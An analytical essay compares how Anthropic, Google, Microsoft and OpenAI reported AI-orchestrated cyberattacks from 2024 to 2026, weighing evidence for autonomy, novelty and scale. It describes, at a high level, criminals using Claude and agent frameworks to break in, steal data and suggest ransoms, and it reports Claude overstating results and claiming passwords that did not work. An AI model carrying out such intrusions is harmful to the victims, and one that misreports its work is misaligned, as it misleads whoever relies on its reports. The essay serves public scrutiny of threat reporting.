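Anthropic's *Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign* (2025) drew more criticism than most misuse reports. Anthropic detected the campaign in mid-September 2025 and attributed it to a Chinese state-sponsored group that it named GTG-1002. The group targeted about 30 organisations, including technology companies, financial institutions, chemical manufacturers and government agencies, and Anthropic confirmed a handful of break-ins. Anthropic estimated that Claude did 80 to 90% of the tactical work, while people chose the targets and approved the main steps.

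Security researchers soon objected that Anthropic had published no indicators of compromise. One of them, Kevin Beaumont, also thought existing defences would probably catch the open-source tools the attackers had relied on. Dan Tentler, founder of the security company Phobos Group, doubted that attackers could get so much more out of the model than other people did. AI CERTs repeats the claim about Claude's share of the work but also mentions researchers who urged caution because there was little independent validation.

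Anthropic did not publish indicators such as server addresses or file fingerprints, which other organisations could have used to search their own records for the same attackers. Rival security companies could also have compared the servers with those of known Chinese groups to test the attribution. Anthropic named no victims either, so outsiders could not ask them about the attacks.

Anthropic based the 80 to 90% figure on the speed, volume and pattern of requests, but did not publish the counts. The figure also depends on what counts as a piece of work. An automated scan of a thousand addresses involves many steps and little judgement, while choosing whom to attack is one step that may matter more than all the rest. Anthropic also reported that Claude often overstated its results and sometimes claimed to have obtained passwords that didn't work, so the share of steps is a poor measure of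 what Claude contributed. Reporting these failures makes Anthropic's account somewhat more believable, because a company that only wanted to impress would probably have left them out.

The day after publication, Anthropic corrected one error in its announcement, changing the attack's speed from thousands of requests per second to thousands of requests, often several per second. The difference is large, but it doesn't affect the main finding. Anthropic also reported that it had notified affected organisations and worked with the authorities, so some people outside the company may have seen more of the evidence than the public did.

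Anthropic has since changed its practice, and its September 2026 report includes indicators for several hacking cases. These cases involve other groups, so the indicators don't settle the argument about GTG-1002. In the same report, Anthropic calls the 2025 campaign "suspected" state-sponsored, whereas the original stated the link as fact, though this may only be looser wording.

Anthropic could read the attackers' commands as they passed through its model, so outsiders can reasonably accept that somebody used Claude to automate much of a real hacking campaign. But they have to take the percentage automated and the link to the Chinese state largely on Anthropic's word.

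### Reasons for silence, and interests in speaking

Companies have good reasons to hold some evidence back. Published indicators can tip off attackers, who then change their tools. The Russian espionage group GTG-20006 used AI agents to check whether security products could detect its malware and to rebuild it if so, which means a published fingerprint might be out of date within days. Victims have a claim to privacy, and so do customers whose stolen API keys an attacker used. Police may need to keep suspects from learning that they have been identified. Exact prompts can teach other people how to get round a model's safeguards, and many are weak evidence of misuse. In October 2025 OpenAI wrote that a meaningful share of threat activity falls into a "gray zone" of requests, such as translating a text or building a website, that may be innocent or abusive depending on context.

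These reasons explain why a company would withhold indicators, names and prompts, but not why it would leave out the period its report covers, the number of accounts it banned or how it chose its cases. Readers would benefit a great deal from those facts, which would seldom help an attacker.

Each company also has something to gain from its message. Microsoft sells protection against the threats it describes, and its March 2026 post promotes a new dashboard for managing the risks of AI. Google's reports likewise promote its security business, and its May 2026 report also praises Big Sleep and CodeMender, its AI tools for finding and fixing software flaws.

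OpenAI's interest is partly in policy, because it needs data centres. Its *June 2026 Threat Report* (2026) describes accounts that used false American identities to spread criticism of data centres. SlashGear's *OpenAI Claims Fake Social Media Accounts Make Americans Hate Data Centers* points out that OpenAI rated this campaign only Category 1. It also cites a Gallup poll in which more Americans opposed a data centre near their home than a nuclear power plant. The accounts may well have been fake, but that wouldn't mean opposition to data centres is mostly foreign propaganda.

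Anthropic's clearest conflict of interest is over distillation, because it accuses its own competitors, including Moonshot and DeepSeek, according to The Next Web. Anthropic also reported favorable results for its most advanced models, Fable and Mythos. It found no misuse of them apart from one distillation case, and it credited Mythos's safeguards with greatly limiting harmful hacking. That may be right, but attackers may also have had less access to those models or hidden their use better. Readers would need figures on access and detection to tell.

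## Where the conclusions agree and where they differ

Until early 2025 the companies agreed that AI made attackers faster without giving them new abilities. From August 2025 their conclusions seem to diverge. By late 2026 Google was reporting attacks with no human involved, while Microsoft wrote that people still directed most complex break-ins. Much of this apparent difference arises because the companies describe events from different times and use words such as "novel" and "at scale" differently.

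### The early agreement

Microsoft and OpenAI said in February 2024 that AI was helping known groups with ordinary tasks. Google reached much the same conclusion in January 2025, finding that attackers using Gemini were becoming more productive but had not yet developed novel capabilities. Google had read prompts to its own model, so this was a separate observation. But all three companies were mostly describing people who asked a chatbot questions, so their agreement provides little evidence about agents that can run an attack themselves.

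### August 2025 to March 2026

Anthropic's August 2025 report, by contrast, described a criminal who had used Claude Code, the company's programming agent, to steal data from at least 17 organisations, including healthcare providers, emergency services and government bodies, and had threatened to publish it. Claude helped with the break-ins, chose which data to take and studied the victims' finances to suggest ransoms, some above $500,000. The report also described a ransomware seller in Britain who seemed unable to write working malware without Claude. Security researchers already knew the methods, but AI had apparently made them available to people who could not have used them alone.

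In October 2025 OpenAI wrote that threat actors were adding AI to "old playbooks" to move faster, and were not gaining novel offensive capability from its models. This contradicts Anthropic less directly than it may seem to, because OpenAI was writing about whether its own models enabled new kinds of attack, while Anthropic's main point was how much one person could now do with AI.

In November 2025, Google reported malware that calls a language model while it runs. Ordinary malware contains its instructions, but Google found that programs such as PROMPTFLUX and PROMPTSTEAL could request new scripts from a model, or changes to their code that would help them avoid detection. Google described this kind of malware as "still nascent" in its full report. In a shorter announcement, it emphasized the change more, writing that attackers no longer used AI "just for productivity gains".

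Microsoft was more cautious in March 2026, writing that most malicious use of AI still consisted of producing text, code or media, and that people kept control of objectives, targets and the decision to deploy an attack. It had seen early experiments with agentic AI but no large-scale use, mainly, it said, because of reliability problems and operational risk. It called efforts to build AI into malware "experimental and uneven".

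Google held a similar view at the time, having written in February 2026 that threat actors were "beginning to show interest" in building agentic tools. The two companies also agreed about AI-enabled malware, but that agreement carries less weight because Microsoft drew its examples from public reporting.

Microsoft's March post contrasts more sharply with its own annual report of five months earlier, which warned that autonomous malware and AI agents could now adapt their tactics "on the fly" (Microsoft, 2025). The two may both be right, because the October statement is about what the software can do and the March one is about what Microsoft had seen attackers do. But someone who read only the October report would probably have thought such attacks were already common.

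### Google's findings in May, September and November 2026

In May 2026 Google reported the first zero-day exploit that it believes an attacker developed with AI. A zero-day is a flaw that the software's maker doesn't yet know about. This one let an attacker bypass two-factor authentication in a widely used administration tool, but only with a valid username and password. According to Google, the flaw came from a mistaken assumption about trust that the programmer had written into the software. Standard testing tools look for crashes and unsafe handling of data, so they tend to miss such errors, but language models are fairly good at finding them.

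Several criminals had planned to use the exploit against many targets at once. Google thinks its warning to the software's maker may have prevented the attack. The case is therefore evidence that AI can help criminals find a new flaw, but not that this one harmed anyone.

The September report described an intrusion in the second quarter of 2026, in which a financially motivated attacker used a group of AI agents to build and launch a mass credential theft in under six hours. Press accounts differ on how it began. ITPro wrote that the attackers used agents both to break into a cloud system and to steal the credentials. CyberInsider wrote that an attacker compromised the victim's cloud infrastructure and combined a coding chatbot, a prompt and a set of prepared instructions for the agents. By that account, a person could have played a larger part in the break-in. The quarter ended in June,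 so the intrusion was closer to Microsoft's March statement than the publication dates suggest.

On 16 November Google announced what its analysts believe is the first cyberattack that AI ran from end to end. They had found a system, which they named exploit_agent, on a server that its operator had left exposed. It monitors popular web applications for security patches, compares the code before and after each patch to infer the flaw, then writes and launches an exploit. It attacks "n-day" flaws, which the maker has already fixed but which remain open on any computer without the patch.

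Otto (2026), in *Google says Russian-speaking hackers ran the first fully automated AI cyberattack*, reports that victims' data on the server pointed to French media, entertainment and education websites. Google called the hackers Russian-speaking because of comments in the code, but did not name a group or state. The comments are modest evidence because they may show the language of the software's author rather than its user.

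Anthropic's September 2026 report is harder to compare with these findings, because hacking is only one of the seven areas of harm it covers. The other three companies have published little on areas such as biological misuse and conventional weapons, so there are hardly any conclusions to compare. Nearly all the misuse Anthropic found involved models other than its most advanced ones, so the cases can't show what an attacker with full access to the most advanced models could do.

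### How Microsoft's position moved

On 2 April, Microsoft's *Threat actor abuse of AI accelerates from tool to cyberattack surface* (2026) repeated the company's March view that there was typically a "human-in-the-loop" and that autonomous AI was not running the campaigns.

By the autumn, Microsoft was publishing its own cases. Weizman and Mudi's *Storm-3168* (2026), a Microsoft post of 25 September, describes agent-driven attacks on customers of Azure, the company's cloud service. The attackers used stolen identities of the kind that programs use to sign in. The Hacker News' *JADEPUFFER-Linked Attackers Used Compromised Service Principals to Delete Azure Resources* (2026) reports that in an 18-hour intrusion they deleted most of the storage accounts they targeted.

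Microsoft describes JADEPUFFER, the security company Sysdig's name for an attack in early July 2026, as the first documented case of automated ransomware extortion. Microsoft has seen other AI-orchestrated intrusions that share elements with it. In all of them, the attackers got in through internet-facing services running software with known flaws.

The annual report of 1 October took account of these events, although its usual reporting period ended in June. *Defending against AI-fueled cyberattacks requires focus on identity, data governance, Microsoft says* (Geller, 2026) highlights the report's warnings that AI was speeding up attacks and making advanced techniques easier. According to a staff summary (Microsoft, 2026), AI helped to orchestrate a campaign in late 2025, completed whole attacks in laboratories between April and June 2026, and carried out autonomous attacks in the real world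 from July. The summary adds that there was still little AI-orchestrated activity and that humans still meaningfully directed most complex intrusions.

Three weeks later, Microsoft published *AI-driven, large-scale nation-state campaign using ARTEX enables supply chain compromise* (2026). A group that Microsoft calls Storm-0940 had used ARTEX, an agentic hacking framework, in an attack involving ConnectWise, which sells software to IT service providers. The attackers then abused application credentials across many organisations' Microsoft 365 systems. Microsoft calls the campaign "AI-driven" in the title, but its description of the post makes the weaker claim that the group used AI to "accelerate" the compromise.

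ARTEX appeared again on 5 November, when Microsoft reported that attackers had used it to search for exposed credentials on GitHub, a site where programmers share code.

Microsoft's view has therefore changed considerably on whether attackers use agents in serious operations, but much less on whether people still direct most complex attacks. Quoting the March post as Microsoft's current position leaves out at least four later publications.

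### What "novel" means

In 2026 Microsoft, Google and Anthropic all wrote that AI-assisted attackers mostly use known techniques. Microsoft's team of test attackers concluded that AI makes it easier to find and exploit existing routes into a system but does not create a new class of attack. John Hultquist, chief analyst at Google's threat intelligence group, thought the November attacks relied on speed and scale rather than "groundbreaking methods".

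In the largest count on this point, Anthropic matched all 13,873 observations of malicious activity in its study of banned accounts to categories in MITRE's ATT&CK catalogue. This is weaker evidence than it sounds, because the categories are broad and would include a phishing email whether a person or a model wrote it. Anthropic says the catalogue has no entries for the behaviour that distinguishes the most dangerous users, such as having an agent run a whole attack and change course without human instruction.

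The companies agree about techniques, but the question remains whether a new way of organising old techniques should count as a new capability. For a defender it probably should, if one attacker can now do in an afternoon what used to take a team several weeks. OpenAI's October 2025 statement doesn't settle the question. It came a year before Google's findings, so it isn't a response to them, and OpenAI's reports since then have dealt mainly with influence operations and scams.

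### What "at scale" means

Two months after Microsoft wrote that it had not seen agentic AI at scale, Google described a shift to the "industrial-scale application of generative models". Microsoft was referring to agents, while Google meant every use of generative AI by attackers, including research and translation. In its March post, Microsoft also described large-scale use of ordinary generative AI by the North Korean IT workers. In September Hultquist went further and said that all threat actors could be assumed to use AI "in some capacity", which would include asking a chatbot to correct an email.

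Scale can also mean the number of victims. The clearest case involves PaperCut, an Australian maker of print management software. Attackers exploited two flaws in its software as zero-days in late August 2026. Riley (2026), in *Google says an AI framework turned security patches into exploits*, reports that security researchers then used language models to produce working exploits within a day of the flaws' disclosure. Four days after disclosure, the security company GreyNoise was tracking a campaign that hit hundreds of organisations, in which the attackers probably used models to build their exploits. In one break-in they gained control of the victim's network within minutes. GreyNoise is not one of the four companies, so this is useful outside evidence, but one large campaign doesn't show that many attackers are running similar ones.

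Google's wider figures are suggestive at best. It counted 22 zero-days that attackers exploited in August 2026, compared with 11 per month earlier in the year and an average of eight per month in 2025. A single month may be unusual, and the count doesn't distinguish flaws that attackers found with AI from those they found without it. After the makers of PHP, a programming language for websites, patched two flaws on 21 October, hundreds of supposed exploits appeared within days. Most were probably AI-generated and did not work, so a count of AI-written exploits would greatly overstate the threat.

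The same caution applies to propaganda. In May Google wrote that AI had given influence operations no breakthrough capabilities. In November it described a contractor that was using Gemini to help build a platform designed to run more than 100,000 social media accounts. That is a change in ambition, but the figure is the platform's intended capacity and doesn't measure how many accounts were running or how many people believed them.

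### What "fully automated" means

People had some part in each of the main cases that the companies have described as autonomous or close to it:

| Case | When it happened | What AI did | What people did |
|---|---|---|---|
| Extortion, reported by Anthropic | Mid-2025 | Helped with break-ins, chose data, suggested ransoms | One criminal directed the operation |
| GTG-1002, reported by Anthropic | September 2025 | An estimated 80 to 90% of the tactical work | Chose targets and approved the main steps |
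| Credential theft, reported by Google | April to June 2026 | Planned, built and ran the campaign | Supplied a prompt and prepared instructions |
| exploit_agent, reported by Google | Reported November 2026 | Found the flaw behind a patch, wrote the exploit and launched it | Set up the system and supplied access to the models |

Kelli Vanderlee, a senior analyst at Google, told Information Age (*Google uncovers AI hacks with no human input*, 2026) that the case was the first Google had identified in which an attacker automated three steps together: finding the vulnerability, writing the exploit and using it to gain access. Microsoft also claims a first, for the earlier July ransomware attack, but the two claims can both be true because Microsoft's is about automated extortion.

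Google found more scripts on the server for exploring a victim's network, guessing passwords and keeping access. The evidence for automation is strongest for the steps up to the break-in, and a person may have run some of the later steps.

The November finding also may not have reversed Google's position of two months earlier. According to Riley, Google wrote in September that it had not seen fully autonomous attack pipelines used on real targets. SecurityBrief Asia reports a narrower claim, that Google had not seen fully autonomous *zero-day* pipelines. The November system attacked flaws that software makers had already patched, so if the narrower version is right, the September statement may still hold.

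Google's publicity makes stronger claims than its analysis. Google's *The era of autonomous attacks has arrived* (2026) is a short announcement of the November findings. Mancini (2026), in *Google: 'The era of autonomous attacks has arrived'*, quotes Google's statement that attackers were building exploits "all without human involvement". He also reports that Google's analysts put the general threat at "Stage 5", in which AI carries out several stages of an attack with at least one human operator involved. The quoted statement describes a particular kind of system, while the Stage 5 assessment describes attacks more generally and is close to what Microsoft wrote in October.

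The companies still judge some of the evidence differently. Google calls the recent cases a "critical inflection point" for defenders, while Microsoft stresses that such attacks are still few. Microsoft also classes GTG-1002 as an AI-assisted campaign, whereas Anthropic presented it as largely autonomous. On the published facts, Microsoft's label seems a little too weak for a campaign in which AI did most of the tactical work. Google's language also seems a little too strong, since Google itself says these systems leave noisy traces and are easier to detect for now.

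### Independent assessments

The UK's National Cyber Security Centre judged in May 2025 that AI would almost certainly make parts of hacking more effective. It thought fully automated, end-to-end advanced attacks were unlikely before 2027 and that skilled people would have to stay involved. Google's November case is evidence against that forecast but may not refute it, because security agencies do not usually count exploiting web application flaws that already have patches as an advanced attack.

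The International AI Safety Report, written by a large group of experts led by the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio, reached a similar conclusion in February 2026. It found that AI was automating more parts of cyberattacks but that nobody had reported a fully autonomous one. That was a fair description at the time, but it was out of date within the year. The report is also only partly independent of the companies, because outside experts learn about real attacks largely from what these companies and other security firms publish.

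Tests of the models provide evidence that doesn't depend on catching an attacker. Microsoft's annual report cites an exercise in which Anthropic's Mythos and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 completed a 32-step attack on an imitation company network without human help. The UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests advanced models, found that GPT-5.5 was the second model to complete its simulated attack on a company network, which the institute estimates would take a person about 20 hours. Microsoft also reports that models anyone can download are about seven months behind the leading closed models at orchestrating attacks. If that gap holds, attackers will be able to run similarly capable models on their own machines, where the four companies can't monitor them.

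The network in Microsoft's 32-step exercise had no defenders, so the result shows that a model can link the steps of an attack, but not that it could do so unnoticed. Craig Costello, a computer scientist at Queensland University of Technology, told Information Age that well-resourced state hackers still had an edge in long, sophisticated operations. He expected smaller criminal groups to benefit because AI lowers the cost of work that might once have required a specialist.
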